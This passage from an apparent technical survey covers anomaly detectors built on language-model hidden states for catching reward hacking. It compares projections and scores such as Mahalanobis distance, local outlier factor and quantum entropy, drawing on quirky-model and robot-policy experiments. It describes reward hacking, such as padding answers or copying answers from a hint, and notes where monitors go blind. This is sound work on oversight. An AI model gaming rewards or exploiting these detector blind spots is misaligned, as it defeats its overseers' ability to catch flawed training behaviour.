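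A labelled classifier can also find the one useful direction among 100 components, while an unsupervised distance has to include all of them. On the quirky models, where the detector had no labelled anomalies, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the top components made it less accurate on average. None of these experiments kept only the low-variance components of a language model's hidden states, so it's unclear whether the most striking image result would hold for language models. I expect PCA to be safest when the detector also uses the residual.

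### Random projection

A random projector maps a hidden state $h$ with $d$ dimensions to $z = Rh$, where $R$ is a $k \times d$ matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. Because $R$ is not fitted to data, it cannot overfit, and the same matrix can be used throughout training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a random matrix to compress gradients to 1,024 dimensions.

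Random projection approximately preserves Euclidean distances. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. For $n$ points and an error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, some linear map to $k$ dimensions keeps every squared distance between two points within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

The formula does not depend on the original width $d$, but the $k$ it requires is large. For 10,000 points and an error of 20%, the numerator is 4 × 9.21 = 36.84 and the denominator is 0.02 − 0.00267 = 0.01733, so $k$ must be at least 2,126. That is more than the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state, so the lemma does not guarantee any reduction for this model. For a batch of 1,536 rollouts and the same error, $k$ must be at least about 1,690. Accepting a larger error lowers $k$, but the denominator never exceeds 1/6,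 so for 10,000 points the formula guarantees nothing below 222 dimensions.

The bound covers the worst of about 50 million pairs, and the distance between a typical pair is distorted much less. For a single pair, the relative error in the squared distance has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 20% at 50 dimensions. A random projection to 50 dimensions may therefore work well in practice, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it, so it has to be tested on real anomalies.

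Preserving Euclidean distance also doesn't help detect point B, which in the two-axis example lies only 1 unit from the mean, closer than most normal points. Along a random direction that happens to weight both axes equally, the reference set has a standard deviation of 2.13, nearly all of it due to the wide axis. A projects to 4.24 and B to 0.71, so A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.33. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before projecting would move A to (2, 0) and B to (0, 5), making B the farther point. In a real hidden state, though, a narrow direction usually combines many coordinates, each of which may vary widely, so standardising them one at a time doesn't reveal it.

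### Autoencoders and sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder $f$ maps a hidden state to a short vector, the decoder $g$ maps it back, and training minimises the average reconstruction error over normal examples:

$$\min_{f,g} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - g(f(h_i)) \rVert^2$$

If an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution spans the same subspace as PCA. Non-linear networks can also fit curved shapes. Suppose normal examples lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so a point there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though it is a distance of 1 from every normal example. An autoencoder with one latent coordinate could store the angle and reconstruct every normal point almost perfectly. It would reconstruct the central point somewhere on the circle, with an error of about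 1.

However, an autoencoder's training objective has the same bias as PCA. Large variations dominate the squared error, so an autoencoder with a small latent space learns them first and may never learn the small ones. Rippel and colleagues argue that this is why detectors trained from scratch on normal images did poorly. Their autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.788, or 0.818 with a more elaborate error score, while Mahalanobis distance on pre-trained features reached 0.952. The autoencoder worked on raw images rather than features, so the gap also reflects the benefit of pre-training.

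Sparse autoencoders compress in a different sense. They usually have more latent coordinates, called features, than the hidden state has dimensions, but only a few are active for any one token. In the top-$m$ version, the encoder sets all but the $m$ largest features to zero:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}_m\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the hidden state space, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ by adding up a few of these directions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because people can recognise what many of the features mean. The features may also help a detector. If a feature never fires on normal examples, it is suspicious when it fires on a new input, and a score can count such features without inverting a covariance matrix.

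Johnston and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features on quirky versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Counting the features that were active on a test example but never on the trusted set gave an average AUROC of 0.737. Mahalanobis distance gave 0.729 on the features, treated as independent, and 0.741 on the raw hidden states. The feature count and the raw distance did well and poorly on the same datasets and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their results. The sparse autoencoders came from the original model rather than the fine-tuned one, so they may have lacked features for whatever the fine-tuning added.

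The reward-hacking monitor of Wilhelm and colleagues passes each token's hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, standardises the features, reduces them by PCA and applies a linear classifier. The autoencoder has 8,000 features, about twice the width of the Llama model they used, so only PCA reduces the number of dimensions, although Wilhelm and colleagues describe the autoencoder's space as lower-dimensional. They tried 2, 64 and 256 PCA components, and at most layers the classifier was more accurate with more components.

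### Maps trained on labels

A label shows the projector which variation matters. With average states $\mu_0$ for normal examples and $\mu_1$ for anomalous ones, the simplest supervised map projects onto the difference between them:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad z = \delta^\top h$$

If some directions are much noisier than others, a better choice is $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each group. This gives noisy directions less weight but again requires the inverse covariance. Another option is partial least squares, which finds several directions along which the hidden state varies with the label. Lee and colleagues compared these approaches for detecting hallucinations.

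| Map | Dimensions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means | 1 | 0.834 |
| Partial least squares | 2 | 0.910 |
| Partial least squares | 5 | 0.941 |
| Singular value decomposition | 100 | 0.929 |
| None (regularised classifier at full width) | about 4,000 | 0.952 |

Five dimensions chosen using labels did better than 100 chosen by variance. The inverse-covariance direction, with shrinkage, reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between the one-dimensional map and the full-width classifier. The difference between the means therefore fell short mostly because it weighted noisy directions incorrectly.

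The full-width classifier performed best overall because it had thousands of labelled examples. Partial least squares with three dimensions did better with 200 or fewer examples, and the full-width classifier did better with 500 or more. Someone studying a newly discovered hack may have only a few dozen examples, so a supervised projection to a few dimensions is probably the better choice in that case.

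The price is blindness to everything the labels don't cover. For any linear projector, if $v$ is a direction with $Pv = 0$, then

$$P(h + v - \mu) = P(h - \mu)$$

and the latent vector is the same however large $v$ is. A projector from 2,048 dimensions to 50 has at least 1,998 independent directions like this. PCA has as many, but there the residual is small for normal examples, so a large one is informative. A supervised projector discards topic, wording and style on purpose, and its residual is large for everything.

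The information a projection discards depends on its training signal. InfoRM learns from human preferences, while GeoAlign learns from the order of rewards within pairs of rollouts. Suppose a program checks only final answers, and a policy sometimes copies the answer from a hint accidentally left in the prompt. Copied and derived answers both earn a reward of 1, so a pair containing one of each gives GeoAlign no label and doesn't directly train the projector to preserve the difference. The projector may still preserve it if copied solutions happen to resemble failed ones.

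If the map ignores some features of the text, this arguably matters less for detecting reward hacking than for detecting other anomalies. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, so it does not systematically strengthen features that have no effect on the reward, and a map that ignores them loses little. This argument holds only if the map keeps everything that affects the reward, including features that were rare or absent in the map's training data. A new hack is likely to exploit those features.

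Supervised directions can also fail on new data. EleutherAI tried a misconception probe, which is a one-dimensional supervised map, on its quirky models. The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.87 for the best online detector, which used no labelled anomalies. In the hallucination experiments, directions learned from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. Those experiments used answers supplied to the model. When Lee and colleagues applied a direction learned from such answers to 817 answers that the model had generated, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. This was a small pilot on one model, but rollouts are also model-generated, so a projector for them should be trained on rollouts.

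### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots are weak evidence

Papers on hidden states often include a two-dimensional plot in which normal and anomalous examples form separate clusters. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses t-SNE plots and a measure of correlation distance to argue that hidden states separate normal behaviour from jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) cites partial clustering in PCA and t-SNE plots to support its claim that hidden states reflect hallucination.

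A PCA plot is a true projection, so a gap in it is a gap in the original space. t-SNE works differently. For each point $i$, it converts distances to the other points into shares that sum to one:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l \ne i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_l\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a plane so that the shares there are similar to the original ones.

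Adding a constant $c$ to every squared distance doesn't change the shares, because the factor $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within two groups and 4 between them, so the distances are 1 and 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances gives 101 and 104, or distances of 10.05 and 10.20. Points in different groups are now barely farther apart than points in the same group, but the shares and the plot are the same as before. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly this effect, because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance.

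The normalisation also distorts how outliers appear. A point's shares sum to one however far away it is, so the algorithm pulls even a very distant point towards its nearest neighbours. A plot used for anomaly detection needs to show how extreme an outlier is, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot reveals neither this nor how distinct clusters are. In its experiments, t-SNE reliably hid sizable groups of outliers inside clusters, and a few adversarially chosen points could largely mask the clusters.

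The proofs concern t-SNE, but UMAP also rescales distances around each point. It measures them relative to the nearest neighbour, so an isolated point has a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour, however far away it is. EleutherAI plotted estimates of how much a model's answer would change if one attention component at layer 1 were replaced by its average. The UMAP plot clearly separated normal from anomalous examples, but in the PCA plot the anomalous examples were only more spread out. Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's neighbourhood is with how crowded its neighbours' are, did less well on these features than EleutherAI expected from the UMAP plot. One possible reason is that the plot included the anomalies, whereas the detector had to learn from trusted examples alone.

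Both methods are also hard to use for scoring new rollouts. Standard t-SNE positions a fixed set of points and doesn't learn a function for placing new ones, so adding a rollout means running it again, which can move all the other points. UMAP's usual software can add a point to an existing plot, but it starts from the positions of the point's nearest neighbours in the reference set, so a rollout unlike anything in that set can land among normal ones.

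## Computing an anomaly score in the reduced space

### Mahalanobis distance

After projection, every rollout is a vector $z$ with $k$ coordinates, and the detector has to turn it into one number. The most common choice is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ lies from the reference mean $\mu$ in units of the reference set's own spread in each direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference set, the distance is

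$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this only divides each deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation before combining them. Correlation makes a bigger difference. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The squared distance is then

$$M^2(z) = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 1.8\,z_1 z_2}{0.19}$$

The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both 2.12 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 2.4 and 45. They differ because the reference set has a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal through the first point and only 0.1 along the diagonal through the second. Each coordinate of the second point is unremarkable on its own, but the combination is rare. If the first coordinate tracked the length of a solution and the second the amount of working in it, (1.5, −1.5) would be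 a long solution with little working.

### Chi-squared p-values

Setting a threshold requires knowing how large the distance can get for normal examples. If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are exact, the squared distance $M^2$ of a normal example is the sum of the squares of $k$ independent standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. An example's p-value is the probability that a normal example scores at least as high. In two dimensions it equals $e^{-M^2/2}$, which gives about 0.31 for the first point and $2 \times 10^{-10}$ for the second.

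The tiny p-value depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption, and no reference set has enough examples to check that assumption so far from the mean. A Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same covariance matrix has heavier tails and gives the second point a p-value of 1/1,024. A batch of 1,536 non-anomalous rollouts would then contain, on average, one or two points at least as extreme.

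Estimating the covariance causes a separate error even when the Gaussian assumption holds. In 50 dimensions, the chi-squared threshold for a 5% false positive rate is 67.5. If the mean and covariance are estimated from 200 examples, about 46% of new normal examples exceed that threshold. With 1,536 examples, about 8% do. A safer threshold is a high quantile of the scores of normal examples held out from the estimate. This requires no distributional assumption, but estimating an extreme quantile takes many examples, because the 99th percentile of 1,000 scores depends on the top ten.

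In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied the chi-squared threshold to policies that play Atari video games. They read 512 numbers from the policy's second-to-last layer, reduced them to 50 by PCA, and fitted a separate Gaussian for each possible action. A game state's score was its squared distance from the nearest Gaussian. They argue that this score also follows a chi-squared distribution. However, the distance from the nearest Gaussian can't exceed the distance from the correct one, so with exact parameters the false positive rate would be at or below the nominal 5%.

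They also tested a robust version of Mahalanobis distance, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the reference examples so that a few outliers among them can't distort the estimates. Half of the test states were outliers, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right 50% of the time. On the game Breakout, with frames from another game as the outliers, ordinary Mahalanobis distance was right 50.4% of the time and the robust version 90.6%.

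The reference set in this comparison contained no outliers, so ignoring them can't explain the robust version's advantage. A tightly packed subset has a smaller covariance, which makes every distance larger and pushes more states over the same threshold. On the game Enduro, the robust version was right 95.9% of the time for five of the six kinds of outlier, which is the accuracy it would get by catching every outlier and wrongly flagging about 8% of normal states. The ordinary version's highest accuracy was 99.4%, which suggests that it wrongly flagged about 1%. Some of the robust version's advantage may therefore come from flagging more states rather than ranking them better. AUROC would have distinguished between these two explanations.

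The advantage of covariance was less clear while the policy was still training. Zhang and colleagues re-estimated the Gaussians from a moving window of recent states, because the policy's features changed as it learned. For some kinds of outlier, the distance computed after standardising each feature separately did as well as or better than either Mahalanobis version. They suggest that noisy covariance estimates may be the cause. A language model's policy also changes during training, so a full covariance matrix may not be worth estimating then unless $k$ is small.

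### When normal examples form several groups

Mahalanobis distance describes the reference set with one mean and one covariance matrix, which works poorly when normal rollouts form separate groups, such as short numerical answers and long proofs. Suppose a latent space has one coordinate, and the reference set contains a tight group at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and a loose group at 10, 12 and 14. Point A at 1.2 and point B at 15 are each 1 away from the closest reference example. For A, that distance is ten times the spacing within the tight group, while for B it is only half the spacing within the loose group.

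| Score | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 1.35 |
| Distance from second-nearest neighbour | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Local outlier factor (two neighbours) | 6.1 | 1.0 |

The overall mean is 6.05, which lies in the empty space between the groups. Mahalanobis distance therefore gives A a lower score than it gives every member of the tight group.

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $z$ to its $m$-th closest reference example. It makes no assumption about the shape of the normal region, so it works well when normal examples lie along a curve or in several groups of similar density. Here the densities differ, so the score ranks the wrong point higher. It also needs enough reference examples to cover the normal region, which becomes difficult as the number of dimensions grows. The choice of $m$ matters when the reference set may contain a few hacks, because with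 $m = 1$ a single hacked rollout in the set gives later copies of the same hack a low score.

Local outlier factor corrects for differences in density. Write $d_m(o)$ for the distance from a reference example $o$ to its own $m$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_m(z)$ for the $m$ nearest reference examples to $z$. The calculation has three steps:

$$r(z, o) = \max\{d_m(o),\ \lVert z - o\rVert\}$$

$$\rho(z) = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{o \in N_m(z)} r(z,o)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \operatorname{LOF}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{o \in N_m(z)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(z)}$$

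The first step replaces very small distances with larger ones, so that density estimates don't jump when two points nearly coincide. The second estimates the density around $z$, and the third compares it with the density around $z$'s neighbours. A's two neighbours are at positions 0.2 and 0.1, so its average distance to them is 1.05 and its density is 0.95. The neighbours have densities of 6.67 and 5. Their average is 6.1 times A's density, and this ratio is A's local outlier factor. B's neighbours, at positions 14 and 12, have densities of 0.33 and 0.25, close to B's own 0.29, so B's factor is about 1. Local outlier factor should do best when some groups of normal rollouts are much tighter than others. A hack with more than $m$ copies in the reference set will look like another normal group.

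An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which repeatedly picks a coordinate and a cut-off at random until it has separated the reference examples. An unusual point ends up alone after fewer cuts. If $\bar h(z)$ is the average number of cuts needed and $c(n)$ is the number expected for $n$ examples, the score is

$$s(z) = 2^{-\bar h(z)/c(n)}$$

For trees built on 256 examples, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A point that takes an average of 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 cuts scores 0.71. The method needs no covariance matrix or distance, and rescaling the coordinates doesn't affect it. It works well when an anomaly has an extreme value on one of a few coordinates. But ten cuts can involve at most ten coordinates, so in a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, most paths will miss the few that matter. Each cut also uses only one coordinate, which makes an unusual combination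 like (1.5, −1.5) harder to isolate than an extreme value.

### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error grows when a model of normal vectors can't rebuild the input accurately. It is most useful when normal examples lie near a curved surface and there are enough of them to learn its shape. An autoencoder with a small latent space tends to neglect low-variance directions, but a denoising autoencoder behaves differently. It learns to recover a vector $h$ after training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For small $\sigma$, the change that an ideal one makes to its input is

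$$r(h) - h \approx \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(h)$$

where $p$ is the density of normal vectors. If $p$ is Gaussian, the gradient is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. The squared error then weights each principal component by $1/\lambda_i^2$, while squared Mahalanobis distance weights it by $1/\lambda_i$. In the correlation example, the point (1.5, −1.5) would have 361 times the squared error of (1.5, 1.5), compared with 19 times the squared Mahalanobis distance.

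Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019), in *State-Reification Networks*, used this kind of reconstruction error to monitor a recurrent language model, an older design that carries one hidden state forward from character to character. The model was trained on Wikipedia text, but during generation its input was its own output, so small departures from the training text could accumulate. The error averaged 103% of its level on real text after 50 generated characters, 112% after 180 and 134% after 300.

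A detector of unusual rollouts that uses human-written text as its reference set may therefore give long rollouts high scores merely because the model wrote them. Using rollouts of similar length as the reference avoids this problem. The drift may differ in size in current language models, because they attend to the whole context instead of compressing it into one state.

### Using the untrusted examples' own statistics

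A shift of five standard deviations in one of 50 directions raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by only 2.5 of that squared distance's normal standard deviations. If 20% of the untrusted rollouts have this shift, their variance along that direction is 1 + 25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 5, while it remains 1 along the other 49. An offline detector can therefore use the untrusted set to find the shifted direction.

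The likelihood ratio compares a Gaussian fitted to the trusted set, $T$, with one fitted to the untrusted set, $U$. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is half the difference between two squared distances:

$$\ell(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[M_T^2(z) - M_U^2(z)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The 49 unchanged directions contribute equally to both distances, so they cancel. Along the remaining direction, normal rollouts average about 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and shifted ones average 11.3. A Gaussian mixture uses these scores to assign untrusted examples to two groups, refits a Gaussian to each group, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It should do best when anomalies form one compact group, but a poor starting split can lead it to the wrong group.

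Quantum entropy first whitens the data using the trusted set's covariance, then computes the covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ of the untrusted vectors in the new coordinates. If $w$ is the whitened vector, the score is

$$q_\alpha(w) = \frac{w^\top Q_\alpha w}{\operatorname{tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

Here $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest variance in any direction. At $\alpha = 0$, every direction has equal weight and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction of greatest excess variance. In the example, $\alpha = 4$ gives the shifted direction a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, and the others a weight of 1. The shift then moves the score by about 17 standard deviations instead of 2.5.

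These calculations assume that the detector has the exact covariance matrices and that anomalies are common. If only 1% of the rollouts have the shift, as with 16 in a batch of 1,536, the variance along that direction is 1.25. Sampling noise alone would raise the largest measured variance in 50 dimensions to about 1.4, so quantum entropy could easily give the wrong direction the most weight. Harmless differences between the trusted and untrusted sets, such as more varied questions in the untrusted set, can cause the same error.

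### Cosine deviation

Sometimes only the direction of a vector matters. With $c$ as a reference direction, cosine deviation is

$$s(z) = 1 - \frac{z^\top c}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

The score is 0 when $z$ points the same way as $c$, 1 when the two are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. It suits differences between hidden states, because the length of a difference may vary for reasons unrelated to the fault, but it misses any anomaly that changes only the length. GeoAlign's Geometric Deviation Index also scores rollouts by direction.

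Noise makes the directions of short vectors unreliable. Suppose each of 50 coordinates has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the noise a typical length of 0.71. A difference that was in exactly the right direction before the noise was added gets a deviation of about 0.18 if its length was 1, and about 0.73 if its length was 0.2. The second value is not far from the 1 expected for a random direction. Weighting each vector by its length would reduce this effect.

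### Combining scores from several layers

A detector that scores every layer separately has to combine the scores. Raw distances can differ in scale between layers, so a simple approach is to standardise each layer's scores on the trusted set and average them across layers. If an anomaly raises the score by one standard deviation at each of 32 layers, a single layer gives an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging all 32 gives almost exactly 1 if the noise is independent between layers, but only 0.84 if every pair of layers has a noise correlation of 0.5. The maximum works better than the average for an anomaly that appears at only one layer.

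Mallen and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the model's answers on easy, truthful examples. They combined the classifiers' outputs into a vector with only one number per layer, then computed that vector's Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers.

Aggregating scores across layers strengthens the ordering the layers share, even when that ordering is wrong. Johnston and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that answered questions about reviews, and computed Mahalanobis distance on estimates of how much each attention component affected the answer. The AUROC averaged 0.441 across individual layers and fell to 0.322 when their scores were aggregated, although layer 31 alone gave 0.809.

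### The quirky-model experiments

Mallen and colleagues wanted models that would answer the same question by two known methods. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training label was the correct answer if the prompt contained the name Alice, and followed an unreliable rule if it contained Bob. For example, under Bob's rules, a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, and a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high.

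The detector learned what was normal from Alice's answers to the easiest 25% of questions. It was then tested on distinguishing Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest 25%, so it had to avoid flagging Alice's answers just because the questions were harder. Mahalanobis distance on the combined classifier outputs reached an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95, depending on which of five supervised methods was used to train the classifiers. These scores were high partly because the name itself helped distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's.

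EleutherAI then made the task harder by using 16 names for truthful answers and 16 for the unreliable rule. The trusted examples used four of the truthful names, and the test used the other 12 along with 12 of the names for the unreliable rule. The first round used Mistral 7B and left out two datasets on which the model hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups. All the scores below use the model's hidden states.

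| Score | Untrusted statistics used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.871 |
| Local outlier factor | No | 0.846 |
| Mahalanobis distance, top principal components only | No | 0.796 |

Dropping the lower-variance components reduced the performance of Mahalanobis distance by 0.075, so those components carried useful signal in a language model too. EleutherAI reports an average for isolation forests only on the estimates of how much attention components affected the answer. On those estimates, isolation forests with 20 trees per layer averaged 0.756, compared with 0.805 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.849 for local outlier factor.

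The unreliable rule often gives the right answer, and the detectors worked about as well in those cases. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.866 when the rule was right and 0.856 when it was wrong, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. Detecting more than wrong answers would be valuable in reinforcement learning, where a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. But a detector that only recognised which group a name belonged to would show the same pattern.

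A result from the 2025 paper supports that explanation. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn the unreliable rule, but local outlier factor still separated the two groups of prompts on that dataset with an AUROC of 0.999. The hidden states may have encoded the type of name even though it hardly changed the model's behaviour.

### Why SciQ, sentiment and NLI were difficult

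On the science questions in SciQ, the trusted answers were nearly all "true" and the correct test answers nearly all "false". The unreliable rule accepts an answer if it appears in the accompanying passage. When the rule wrongly gives "true", the model's state may therefore be closer to the trusted examples than when it correctly gives "false". This would explain why Mahalanobis distance at layer 25 of Mistral had an AUROC of 0.384, worse than chance. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because local outlier factor still reached 0.987 on the population questions, where the reversal was even more complete.

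The sentiment questions ask whether a review is positive, and the unreliable rule calls it positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000. In EleutherAI's plots of layer 16, the main directions of variation separated examples by their correct answer and partly separated cases where the two methods agreed from cases where they disagreed. They didn't separate normal from anomalous examples, and those at layer 28 did so only slightly. Johnston and colleagues found that the models had learned the unreliable rule well on this dataset, so the poor separation wasn't caused by a lack of anomalous behaviour.

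Quantum entropy still reached 0.975 on Mistral's sentiment questions after aggregation, while local outlier factor reached 0.658. The hidden states contained the difference, but it was hard to locate using the trusted set alone. An online detector can't use the extra information that quantum entropy had.

In NLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The unreliable rule is to check whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". On Mistral, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on the hidden states but 0.957 on the estimates of each attention component's effect on the answer. One possible reason is that the model needs to represent the negation under both methods, but bases its answer on it only under the unreliable one. Any score computed from the hidden state would then differ little between the two methods. However, quantum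 entropy recovered part of the signal from the hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.814.

### What the 2025 paper added

Johnston and colleagues extended the tests to Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried features from sparse autoencoders and from a normalising flow, a network that transforms hidden states into coordinates with a known distribution. Because the transformation is invertible, the flow can assign a probability density to any hidden state. This density can serve as an anomaly score, with lower values indicating more anomalous states.

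Their overall averages are misleading because they combine datasets where detection was nearly perfect with datasets where it was close to chance. The separate averages for Llama on the two kinds of dataset are below.

| Features and score | Five arithmetic datasets | Five other datasets | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states, local outlier factor | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.762 |
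| Sparse autoencoder, count of features absent from trusted set | 0.997 | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.480 | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow, density | 0.659 | 0.503 | 0.581 |

Neither new kind of feature worked on the datasets where the plain hidden states had failed. The flow's density did badly even on arithmetic, possibly because the flow was trained on the original model and so its density fit neither the fine-tuned model nor the trusted questions. Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output did much better because it used a mean and covariance estimated from the trusted set.

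Some of the five other datasets were not a fair test. Johnston and colleagues say that Llama didn't learn to behave differently on SciQ and the hemisphere questions, and elsewhere they add NLI, but the averages include all three. Without them, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and local outlier factor 0.843, which reverses their order. Mahalanobis distance still failed on population and sentiment, where it scored only 0.491 and 0.541 even though Llama did learn the unreliable rules.

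The ranking is just as unstable on Mistral. The paper gives 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance, down from 0.871 in the earlier post, and doesn't explain the change. Local outlier factor stayed at 0.846, so it went from second place to first. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of these two scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice between them probably matters little.

Changing the detector's input features made more difference than changing the score. Mahalanobis distance on hidden states and local outlier factor on the attention estimates had a correlation of only 0.60. In EleutherAI's first round, though, combining the two kinds of feature in a single Mahalanobis distance gave 0.850, slightly less than the hidden states alone.

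Among the offline scores on Mistral, quantum entropy averaged 0.936, compared with 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the Gaussian mixture. This comparison is biased towards quantum entropy, because the paper's per-dataset results include aggregated scores for it but only single-layer scores for the other two. On the nine datasets that both cover, single-layer scores average 0.806 for quantum entropy and 0.750 for the likelihood ratio, about half the gap between their overall averages. Quantum entropy may also do better because it concentrates on one direction, while the likelihood ratio has to estimate the untrusted covariance in every direction.

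### A test on robot policies

The quirky models answer short questions with a single token, but *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) tested Mahalanobis distance on longer sequences of actions from robot policies built on vision-language models. These policies take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. At each step, the monitor reads a hidden state just before the policy produces an action and measures its distance from the states in successful demonstrations. A rollout's score is the largest distance at any step.

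Lyu and colleagues compared a single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians and nearest neighbours on long tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. The table shows each method's AUROC for telling failed rollouts from successful ones.

| Model of normal states | Training data | New rollouts of the same tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.798 | 0.709 | 0.641 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.959 | 0.593 | 0.422 |
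| Nearest neighbours | 0.822 | 0.658 | 0.552 |

The mixture fit its training data closely but did worst on all other data. Another table in the paper swaps the single Gaussian's last two values, but this doesn't change the ranking because the single Gaussian leads in both columns. When eight direct measurements of the robot's position replaced the hidden state, nearest neighbours came first in every column. This fits the general expectation that flexible scores need few dimensions or many examples.

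Another test used 600 simulated rollouts of a policy called $\pi_0$ on simpler object-handling tasks; 341 succeeded and 259 failed. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.922. At the chosen threshold, the monitor flagged 156 of the failures and only three of the successes, but missed the other 103 failures (40%). Raising recall much further would flag more successful rollouts, because the two groups' scores overlap.

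That overlap means a policy can fail while its hidden states stay within the range of successful runs. For example, a slightly misplaced grip may produce normal-looking hidden states until the object falls. The monitor did flag all 65 rollouts that reached an unsafe state. Lyu and colleagues also tested it on a real robot by putting the target out of reach. Without the monitor, the robot's built-in safety system had to stop it in all 20 trials. With the monitor on, it paused the robot before the safety system had to in 16 of 20. In both cases the policy had probably entered a situation unlike its demonstrations, which is what the distance measures.

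Object handling was also the easiest setting for the score. In a separate test with 500 rollouts from each of four task collections, the AUROC was at least 0.965 for object handling and between 0.555 and 0.709 for the other three. A language model's mistake in a proof would probably be just as hard to detect by distance alone if both the mistake and the proof were of familiar kinds.

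## Detecting reward hacking by distance from the responses of the model before reinforcement learning

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a reward model that is harder to hack. InfoRM computes the reward from a short vector for each response, and they found that the vectors of hacked responses lay far from those of the SFT model's responses. In 2025 they turned this observation into a statistical test, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), meant to measure how severe the hacking is at any point in training.

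### A reward model with a bottleneck

A standard reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with an added linear layer that turns the last layer's hidden state into a single number, the reward $r$. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where $x^w$ is the one a person preferred and $x^l$ is the one they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that preference as

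$$p(x^w \succ x^l) = \sigma\big(r(x^w) - r(x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and training maximises its logarithm. A reward gap of 2, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%.

Many reward functions fit the same set of preferences. People often prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be long, so a reward model can fit the data fairly well by rewarding length. A policy trained on that reward learns to pad its answers with unnecessary text.

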